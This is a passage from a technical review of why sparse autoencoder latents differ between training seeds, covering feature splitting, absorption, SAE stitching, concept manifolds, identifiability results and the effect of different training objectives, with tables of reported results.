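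Real latents cluster in some parts of the space, which raises these figures. If all the directions lay within the same 450 dimensions, four of them would capture about 13%. One control is to rebuild each latent from k other latents in its own run. If k latents from the other run do no better, the latent has no special relation to that run's dictionary.

A rotation within a small subspace can pass the test just as a merge does. But rebuilding a rotated latent exactly may require a negative weight, as in the earlier three-dimensional example, so restricting the weights to positive values helps distinguish rotations from merges.

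### Splitting, composition and absorption

Feature splitting replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Suppose another run has a single latent p for both, and the narrower latents are 0.64p + 0.77q and 0.64p − 0.77q, where q is a perpendicular direction for letter case. Neither reaches a cosine similarity of 0.7 with p, but their sum is a multiple of p, so together they reconstruct it exactly. p alone captures only 41% of the squared length of each narrower latent.

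In composition, a single latent represents a combination of features that could have had separate latents. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE with six latents, for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with nine, for every combination. If the six directions are perpendicular, "blue" and "square" reconstruct "blue square" exactly. But with positive weights, the best approximation to "blue" from the combined latents uses the three that include blue and captures only 75% of its squared length. The nine combined latents span five dimensions, compared with six for the separate ones, because every combination contains equal amounts of colour and shape.

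Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features and made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. One latent learned feature 0 but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. Another learned the sum of the two features and fired alone in those cases. This is sparser because one latent with activation √2 replaces two with a total activation of 2. A run without absorption would have separate latents for features 0 and 1, which would span the same subspace as the two latents here.

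| Relation | Spans of the two groups | Rebuilding in one direction | Rebuilding in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The narrow latents add a dimension | Broad from narrow: 100% with two | Narrow from broad: 41% with one |
| Composition | Six dimensions against five | Combined from separate: 100% with two | Separate from combined: 75% with three positive weights |
| Absorption | The same | Absorbing from separate: 100% with two | Separate from absorbing: 100% with two if one weight is negative, otherwise 50% |

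All three would pass the sparse test in at least one direction, so researchers need to run it in both. The split would leave the span unchanged if its parts kept the broad latent's direction, or if the first run had a separate latent for letter case.

In real SAEs, absorption may barely affect matching. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent for words starting with "S" that fails to fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier they trained to detect words starting with "S". But it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent, so the two add similar amounts of that direction. Removing this component from the "short" latent would barely change its direction (the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.99). A run with absorption and a run without it could therefore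 match on both latents but differ in when the general latent fires.

### Adding one SAE's latents to another

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which inserts a latent from one SAE into another and measures the change in reconstruction error. If e is the receiving SAE's error on a token and c is what the new latent adds, the squared error changes by ‖c‖² − 2e·c. The average squared error falls only if, on average, more than half of the latent's contribution was missing from the reconstruction. If the receiving SAE already represented that content, the new latent adds it a second time and the error rises.

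Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its highest cosine similarity with any of the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7, and to increase the error if it was above 0.7. They call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. They sorted latents by this threshold because testing every combination was infeasible.

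The SAE with 1,536 latents has 657 novel latents relative to the one with 768. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for about half of the gap. The smaller SAE also does worse where these latents fire. When the "make sure" latent mentioned earlier is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

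Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity is above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. In some groups, one latent splits into two, while in others a single latent from the larger SAE resembles several in the smaller one. The swaps reduce the average number of active latents. By combining additions and swaps, they can move from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, with lower average error at each step.

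These results compare SAEs of different sizes, not different seeds. A larger SAE has room for features that a smaller one must leave out, and its latents can be more specific. Two SAEs that differ only in seed have the same capacity, so neither should have more specific latents overall, although they could still divide particular concepts differently. Leask and colleagues also compared seeds for SAEs with 3,072 latents and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The remaining 6% are too few to say much about the TopK SAEs of the same size, in which Delisle and Tan matched only 46.6% of latents.

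The stitching measurement could help separate the two explanations for the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found to occupy a reproducible region. Adding one run's unstable latents to the other should reduce the error if each run selects different rare features, and increase it if the runs use different bases for the same content. The test would have to rely on the measured change in error rather than the 0.7 threshold, which would label a rotated latent as novel.

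### Breaking decoder directions into parts

Leask and colleagues also trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction, and the meta-latents together explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

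The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

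This is close to a sparse recombination test because the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. A few latents from one SAE can therefore partly rebuild a latent from a separately trained SAE.

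The 55% figure is far above the roughly 5% that four of 2,304 fixed random directions would capture. This comparison somewhat favors the meta-SAE, because its directions were fitted to the data they explain. A meta-SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance would be a fairer baseline. The unexplained 45% of the variance may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the Einstein latent is more than a combination of other latents.

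### What unmatched latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose found that unmatched latents are usually unrelated in meaning to their assigned partners. For example, one fires on definite articles and similar words in legal language, while its partner fires on punctuation and short connecting words. Another fires on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its partner fires on punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples because the first latent had a good description and the second a poor one, so the examples show that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

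An unrelated partner doesn't rule out a combination, because several other latents could share the content. Paulo and Belrose did not test for this.

They argue that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Other work had found that absorption increases with longer training, which instead increased agreement between their seeds. They make a similar argument from the number of active latents. Larger dictionaries are the exception, since both absorption and disagreement increase with size. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available metric had mostly been used at a different point in the network and may not detect absorption at theirs.

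The number of unique latents fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one. A power law fitted the curve better with a constant added, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many seeds were used. Paulo and Belrose conclude that finding features is a "compositional problem" of dividing activation space into useful categories, which can be divided further. This is consistent with splitting and composition, but it is an interpretation of the low match rate, and they did not measure it.

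Suvorikova and colleagues allow one latent to correspond to several across seeds. They weight each latent by its energy, the mean square of its activation, and move one run's energy onto the other's so that, overall, it goes between latents with firing patterns as similar as possible. In a tiny story-writing model, 99% of the energy of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" goes to one latent in another run, but accounts for only 55% of that latent's energy. This would fit the second latent having a broader role, but it is only suggestive, because the method must assign all the energy somewhere, even when no good counterpart exists.

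### The nearest test across seeds

Li tested whether a group of latents could replace an unmatched one in vision models, comparing what latents contribute on every token, not just their decoder directions. One version of the test greedily picks up to eight latents from the other seed and adds them together, each at its original strength. The other uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of all the latents while discouraging large weights. Li then compared the effects of removing the original latent and its replacement, using the same tolerance as for one-to-one partners.

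Weak matches here are pairs whose decoder or encoder cosine is at most 0.7.

| Setting | Weak matches | Passes, up to eight latents | Passes, all latents | No latent helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2,048 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,222 | 0 | 4 | 89% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 544 | 5 | 11 | 86% |

In the last column, the greedy search stopped at once because no latent brought the replacement closer to the original. Ridge regression did help in the half-size setting, where it raised total passes from 1,790 to 1,852. At most 11 of the additional passes were weak matches, so recombination mainly improved matches that were already close.

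This is good evidence against one simple kind of split, where several latents keep the original latent's direction and divide up its inputs. Their contributions would add up to the original latent's on every token, so they should pass.

Li's test is much weaker evidence against other combinations. Suppose that all nine colour-shape combinations are equally common. "Blue" and "square" together reproduce the direction of "blue square" exactly, but they also fire on blue circles and red squares. Their best weighted sum therefore reproduces only a third of the contribution of "blue square", and Li's greedy search would select neither. The same problem affects a change of basis among latents that fire together, because each latent in one run then carries content from several in the other. Li's test shows that removing a fixed group of latents rarely has the same effect as removing an unmatched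 latent, but it doesn't show that the decoder directions are unrelated.

### What the missing test would show

Running the sparse test on existing dictionaries would take little compute because it needs only their decoder directions. If two to four latents with positive weights captured most of an unmatched direction, and far more than they captured of a random vector, the explanation would probably be splitting, composition or absorption. A good fit that depended on negative weights would suggest absorption or a change of basis in a few dimensions.

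If the captured share stayed near chance, the direction could be missing from the other run or could be noise. Stitching could help distinguish these, because adding a missing feature to the other SAE should reduce its error and adding noise should not. But a result near chance would not rule out that the two runs use different bases for the whole region of about 450 dimensions that the unstable latents occupy. Reconstructing one latent's direction could then take hundreds of the other run's latents, and that many could reconstruct a random vector almost as well.

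## Do concepts with several dimensions explain the disagreement?

Some concepts need more than one direction. Days of the week repeat in a cycle, for example, so a language model might represent them as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. If a model stores a concept as a shape inside a small subspace, two SAE runs could learn different latents that cover the same subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer this as a reason why SAEs disagree across runs. They have good evidence that SAEs spread such concepts over many latents, but they did not compare SAEs trained with different seeds.

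### Curved concepts in small subspaces

Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that vary one thing at a time, such as a person's age or the temperature outside. Along the leading principal components, days of the week lie around a circle, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They call these shapes manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces on which nearby points have similar meanings. The model appears to use these manifolds, because when the researchers gradually moved an activation from one value towards the next, the probabilities of related words also changed smoothly.

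The choice of latents can be arbitrary when a concept has more than one dimension. For example, suppose a concept's values lie evenly around a circle centred on zero. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three latents to reach every point. Three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough, because every point is an exact sum of non-negative amounts of the two nearest. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another set that works equally well. If a second run's latents are 60 degrees away from the first run's, the best cosine similarity between them is 0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane.

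This freedom can disappear when the data is concentrated at particular points. Days of the week, for example, occupy only seven points on their circle. An SAE with enough latents can give each day its own latent, which makes different runs more likely to learn the same seven.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present in the input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual model, with one direction per feature. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it and the group has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

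Their theorem gives conditions under which an SAE captures a manifold. The manifold must lie in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and the dictionary must contain k latents that span exactly that subspace. The absolute cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary must be less than 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold with a small error, an idealised encoder can reconstruct it from those k latents alone, with an error of the same order.

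Those conditions are strict. The limit on the cosine is 0.33 for a plane and 0.2 for three dimensions, and even 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically include a pair with a cosine of about 0.21. The idealised encoder can also use negative amounts of a latent, which an SAE cannot. The theorem also allows more than one basis. In the earlier three-dimensional example, both the latents a, b and c and the latents u, v and w would qualify, although no latent in one set matches any in the other.

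When a dictionary has spare latents, the SAE can assign different ones to different parts of a manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. This is different from Delisle and Tan's "tiles", which reconstruct PC1. Tiling has two forms, which produce different patterns of activity.

| Regime | Latents used for the manifold | Latents that fire on one input | Relation between the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
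| Capture | About one per dimension | All of them | They fire together |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few | They exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more | A subset that shifts gradually along the manifold | Mixed |

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from 48 known manifolds, six each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made every data point the sum of points from four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they selected the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed the manifold's contribution to the data.

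This score peaked at about four active latents and fell on both sides. With fewer, the autoencoders split manifolds among unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired on every point and became less specific.

Even at the peak, the latents can't fully capture the manifolds. Four active latents for four manifolds leaves one for each, and a single latent can only reach points along one ray. The manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so exact reconstruction would typically take ten or more active latents. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its 48 manifolds need only 126 dimensions in total and can fit into the 128 available without overlapping.

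### How real SAEs divide up a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and reconstructed each known manifold from a growing number of latents. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, which fits dilution better than capture. Some of these latents are easy to interpret. Most of the SAEs represent calendar years with some latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

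It is hard to find all the latents that belong to one manifold. They may point in quite different directions, and under shattering they may almost never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore borrow the Ising model from physics. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i fires and to −1 if it doesn't, and fit the probability of each pattern of firing as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between two latents once the model has allowed for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Grouping latents by the size of their couplings, whatever the sign, can therefore find shattered manifolds as well as captured ones.

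In the synthetic data, the groups line up with the true manifolds. In a small test on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while decoder cosine and ordinary correlation did not. They describe this kind of recovery as unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

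### Why an SAE would use more latents than dimensions

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Covering the circle with more latents, each of which fired less often, reduced the loss slightly. They warn that an SAE may use extra latents this way instead of learning rarer features. If so, curved concepts could also lead runs to miss different rare features, and that disagreement would not be a change of basis.

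In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that if a concept has more dimensions than the number of latents an SAE can use for it at once, the total number of latents needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if the concept is a circle and only one latent can be active at a time, a permitted error of 10% of the radius lets each latent cover 5.7 degrees on either side, so covering the whole circle takes 32 latents.

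Their other result applies even when enough latents can be active. Adding latents between the basis directions lowers an SAE's L1 penalty because, as with PC1, one aligned latent needs less total activation than two that combine to give the same vector. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic features of known dimension. With 64 active latents, the SAEs used about 8 latents for each four-dimensional feature and 32 for each sixteen-dimensional one, or about two per dimension, one for each direction along every axis. With 32 active latents, the SAEs still used about 8 for each four-dimensional feature, but they spread each sixteen-dimensional feature over nearly 650 latents and explained only 47% of the variance in its subspace.

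Splitting a concept doesn't necessarily make SAEs learn different latents for it across seeds. The L1 penalty further encourages SAEs to split concepts, yet Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with this penalty learn more similar latents across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

### Whether Bhalla and colleagues tested the claim about seeds

In their introduction, Bhalla and colleagues argue that many bases or tilings can represent the same manifold, so runs with different starting weights may produce "different but equally valid decompositions". The circle example shows this is possible. But they list only one trained SAE per configuration, so no two differ only in seed.

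The closest evidence comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who compared SAEs with different architectures. They used optimal transport, which finds the best overall correspondence between two sets of latents. Decoder directions aligned weakly, and activations on random data aligned only slightly better, but activations on inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly. The researchers conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry of a concept even when they don't preserve individual latents.

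Some of this agreement is probably automatic, because the SAEs all reconstruct the same activations, and the prompts for one manifold differ in little except the concept's value. SAEs with random decoders would be a useful baseline.

"Equally valid" is also stronger than the evidence supports. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane, some axes were correct, but training produced different ones that gave equally good reconstructions.

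### The small-groups prediction

If this explanation is right, unmatched latents should form small groups, one per concept, and each concept's group should span the same few dimensions in every run. This agreement would be easy to recognise, because two groups that span the same four of 768 dimensions have an overlap of 1, while the chance level is 4/768, or about 0.005.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 for unstable latents. Either many small groups or one broad region could produce that rank, so it doesn't establish whether concepts with several dimensions explain the disagreement.

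The match rates are harder to reconcile with small groups. Suppose that each run covers a concept's subspace with a positive and a negative latent along each of several perpendicular axes, randomly oriented within the subspace. The chance that a latent has a match at 0.7 in another run then depends only on the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Latents per run | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
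| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 75% |
| 8 | 16 | 29% |
| 12 | 24 | 9% |
| 16 | 32 | 3% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.8% |

A concept would need about 14 dimensions for its latent to match in no more than 5% of runs, and about 20 for the latent to have an even chance of matching in none of 95 runs. Denser coverage of the subspace would make matches even more common. Circles and bowl-shaped surfaces might therefore help explain latents with intermediate reappearance rates, but they poorly explain the unstable latents whose geometry Gerasimov and colleagues measured.

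This calculation assumes that the latents lie entirely inside the concept's subspace. Latents that mix the concept with unrelated content could match less often. But the explanation predicts that each group of latents spans the same few dimensions in every run, and groups of these mixed latents would not.

### Evidence from groups of latents

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that fire on the same tokens in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. They removed weak links between latents until no connected group had more than 200. Most latents ended up alone, but some of the remaining groups make sense as a whole. One group has latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of", and text that activates both the "some of" and "all of" latents ranges from "many of" to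 "almost all of".

Larger SAEs had fewer and smaller groups of this kind, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agree less across seeds. Latents that fire together are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement. Shattered manifolds remain a possible source, since their latents rarely fire together and would be missed by this method.

Dalili and Mahdavi grouped latents by decoder direction instead, and counted the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance within each cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions in an SAE for Mistral 7B, and 2.18 times as many in one for GPT-2. Even ten perpendicular latents would give a ratio of 1.25, since eight dimensions would cover 80% of their variance. Grouping latents that point in similar directions also lowers the number of dimensions needed. The ratios are therefore only modest evidence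 that these latents share small subspaces, and each comes from a single SAE.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* is the most direct test across seeds. It examines five unstable latents in a protein model, four that respond to zinc-binding sites and one that responds to a histidine in a particular motif. For each one, the researchers took the latents in each seed whose firing correlated most strongly with it, up to eight per seed, and compared their spans. The overlap of 0.13, mentioned earlier, was no higher than for latents that had failed a test of interpretability. It is above the chance level of 0.02 for eight dimensions out of 384, but only about as much as if the spans shared one dimension of eight.

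This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the sample is only five latents and ordinary correlation was one of the measures that failed to group latents by concept on Llama. If an SAE has split a manifold among many latents, choosing latents that fire together will leave out most of the ones that cover it.

### SAEs that learn subspaces as units

Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) uses groups of decoder directions as its units, which avoids having to find the groups afterwards. It keeps the groups with the strongest total response and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates inside an active group can take any value, including negative ones. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

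When a single concept's values cover a sphere evenly, every optimal solution provably uses one group that spans the concept's subspace. The group therefore makes the same contribution to the reconstruction in every solution, although its internal axes are arbitrary. The proof doesn't extend to activations that contain several concepts at once.

SASA was compared with three kinds of ordinary SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active coordinates, and SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six.

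| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a concept family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Absorption for concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Absorption for first letters (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Model's predictive performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The family absorption test favours SASA somewhat because it compares a whole group with single latents. SASA still does better on the first-letter test, which scores individual coordinates for every method. But its reconstructions are slightly worse, and its groups are harder to describe in words.

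The groups also affect the model's output. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B prompts that name a month in a sentence, then repeat the sentence but stop just before the month. Removing the month group's subspace from the activation at the first mention cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained several seeds but used them only to estimate the spread of their scores. Comparing the groups' spans between those seeds would test the small-groups prediction directly. With six directions per group, the chance level would be below 0.01. A close match between seeds would also be hard to attribute to a region that all groups share, because groups within one run are well separated. In a GPT-2 SASA with half as many decoder directions, the largest cosine between the main directions of two groups had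 a median of 0.13.

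## Can different training make the individual latents agree?

Learning whole subspaces as units leaves open which latents to use inside them. Researchers can instead change the training so that individual latents agree across seeds. This agreement is evidence about the model only if the structure of its activations singles out one set of latents that training with the usual objective does not find. Without such a set, the agreement comes from the new training method.

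Both cases have appeared already. On an evenly filled circle, no set of axes is better than any other. The synthetic plane that Gerasimov and colleagues built did have correct axes, but ordinary training did not find them.

### When the activations determine the latents

SAEs draw on an older field, dictionary learning, which studies when a set of directions can be identified from data points that each combine only a few of them. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of k latents. All the activations that use the same k latents lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and if the latents' strengths vary enough, those activations determine the subspace. Two of these subspaces that have exactly one latent in common should meet only along that latent's line. Any other dictionary that rebuilds the data from k latents at a time has to reproduce both subspaces, so it needs a latent on the same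 line.

The argument requires k to be small, since large patches overlap in more than a line. Latents must also co-occur in varied enough combinations that each is the only one shared by some pair of sets. If two latents always fire together, the data determine the plane they span but not the axes within it. Finally, no latent in the two sets can be a linear combination of the others, which rules out three latents in one plane. In the synthetic plane, more than half of all pairs of activations contain at least three planar features between them. The correct axes were still recoverable, so the conditions are sufficient for a unique answer but not necessary.

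Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply an exact theorem of this kind to TopK SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, a later version of their position paper. The theorem assumes the spark condition, under which two different codes, each with at most k active latents, never produce the same vector. If two dictionaries meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a suitable collection of activations, their latents must be the same except for order, sign and scale.

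The collection that the theorem provides has k × C(F, k)² activations, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from F. With 3 active latents out of 16, that is 940,800 activations, while Song and colleagues' toy dataset with the same numbers of latents has 50,000. With 64 out of 16,384, the number has more than 360 digits. Smaller collections may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't explain why trained SAEs agree. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify this assumption on real activations, and treat high agreement there as an empirical result.

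### Allowing for reconstruction error

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives a definition that tolerates small differences. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with dictionaries D and D′ and codes z and z′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the latents, with sign changes allowed, satisfies

‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

on essentially every input, where Π is the matrix that reorders the latents and changes their signs. The definition puts no upper limit on the two tolerances, so it only has force when they are small.

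It covers codes as well as dictionaries because a fixed dictionary can allow several codes. The paper proves this with a dictionary that contains two pairs of latents in one plane. For example, let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, and let p and q be a + b/2 and a/2 + b, both scaled to length 1. Then the vector a + b can be coded with a and b, or as 0.745p + 0.745q. Both codes use two latents and have no error, so their TopK loss is the same. An L1 penalty is lower for the second code, because its total activation is 1.49 instead of 2.

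The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. In the proof, all the latents lie in a k-dimensional subspace, whereas the latents of any useful SAE of a language model would span more than k dimensions.

To rule out such cases, the paper uses the restricted isometry property from signal processing:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

When δ is small, the latents in use are close to perpendicular, and codes that differ a lot must produce vectors that differ a lot. The spark condition only requires different codes to produce different vectors. Checking the property for every possible set of latents is infeasible, so the paper's approximate version requires it only for combinations of two sets that the SAE uses. If both SAEs satisfy this condition, use varied enough sets of active latents, and have small enough reconstruction errors, their dictionaries and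 codes must nearly agree.

The proof requires a very small error. With 40 active latents, the error would have to be below about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation on every input, even if all the latents used together were perpendicular. On Pythia 160M, where the researchers scaled activations to length 1, the mean squared error is 0.148 to 0.179, which corresponds to an error of about 40% of the length, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these SAEs. The guarantee is also conservative, because one of the paper's synthetic experiments reached almost perfect agreement with an error of about 3%.

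The researchers also corrected the theorem after publication. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found that their condition on how much the activations vary was too weak. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives its starting assumptions from the new condition.

### What the identifiable SAE gained

The paper makes three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK allows negative activations, so one latent can cover both directions along a line. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on similar directions among latents that tend to fire together. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

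The table compares SAEs trained from different seeds, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Method | Pythia 160M: error | Code overlap | Dictionary cosine | DINOv2: error | Code overlap | Dictionary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
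| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

Allowing negative activations produced all of the improvement on Pythia, and the penalty then reversed part of it. This suggests that much of the disagreement between codes comes from requiring non-negative activations, which is a design choice in the SAE rather than a property of the model.

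The penalty is designed to reduce the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the others in its set, averaged over the set. On Pythia it lowered this average from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 or so expected for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. The latents used together were therefore almost as distinct as random directions, but the dictionaries agreed slightly less. When a separate solver computed the codes, the penalty raised their overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. Better-separated latents evidently make the codes easier to reproduce, but this didn't help the SAE's own encoder on Pythia.

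iSAE-ME reconstructs best, yet it scores below plain TopK on both measures of agreement. (The distance between its codes did shrink on Pythia, from 0.49 to 0.30 relative to their size.) On synthetic data, by contrast, the three changes together raised code overlap from 0.113 to 0.997 and the dictionary cosine from 0.606 to 0.999. Those data consist of random directions with positive and negative coefficients, which suit the method by construction. The paper attributes the remaining gap on real activations mainly to optimization, but it could also be that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

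### Different objectives on the same activations

Gerasimov and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. If the amount of disagreement between runs depended only on these activations, it should be similar for every kind of SAE.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
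| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

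BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. The SAE types rank in the same order at other cosine thresholds.

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they explain less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That is only part of the explanation, because the objective still matters when reconstruction is equal. JumpReLU with 93 active latents per token and TopK with 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, yet 3.8% of JumpReLU's latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's. ReLU with 91 active latents is within a percentage point of TopK with 32 in variance explained, and its share of unstable latents is about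 a ninth as large, although it uses nearly three times as many latents per token.

The results in the table are less encouraging for latents with intermediate reappearance rates, which make up most of the unmatched latents in a typical pair of runs. They are 38% of the dictionary for TopK with 64 active latents and about 36% for JumpReLU with 93. Their share falls to 19% or 23% with the ReLU SAEs and about 26% with HierarchicalTopK, but all of these SAEs explain less variance than TopK with 64.

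Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss weights errors. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, and unstable latents may lie there. Weighting those directions more heavily reduced instability, but the autoencoders explained much less variance. Explained variance is a somewhat unfair test of this change because it still weights errors the original way.

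### Longer training and pooling

More training doesn't remove the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the main TopK SAE on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. The unstable share was already between 8% and 10% at one billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training may have barely reduced it.

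Combining several training runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, skipped any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining direction reappears. They initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 most recurrent directions and trained it on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its latents were slightly easier to describe (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects.

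Recurrence is high partly because the method selects directions that recur. It is more informative that a dictionary can replace most of its unstable latents with directions that other runs found more often and lose almost no explained variance. Each run must therefore have missed some recurrent directions that would have worked about as well. During the brief training, however, some latents drifted towards directions that rarely reappear. Some of these directions seem to lower the reconstruction loss, so unlucky starting weights are probably not the only reason that runs learn them.

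### When the dictionary is the wrong size

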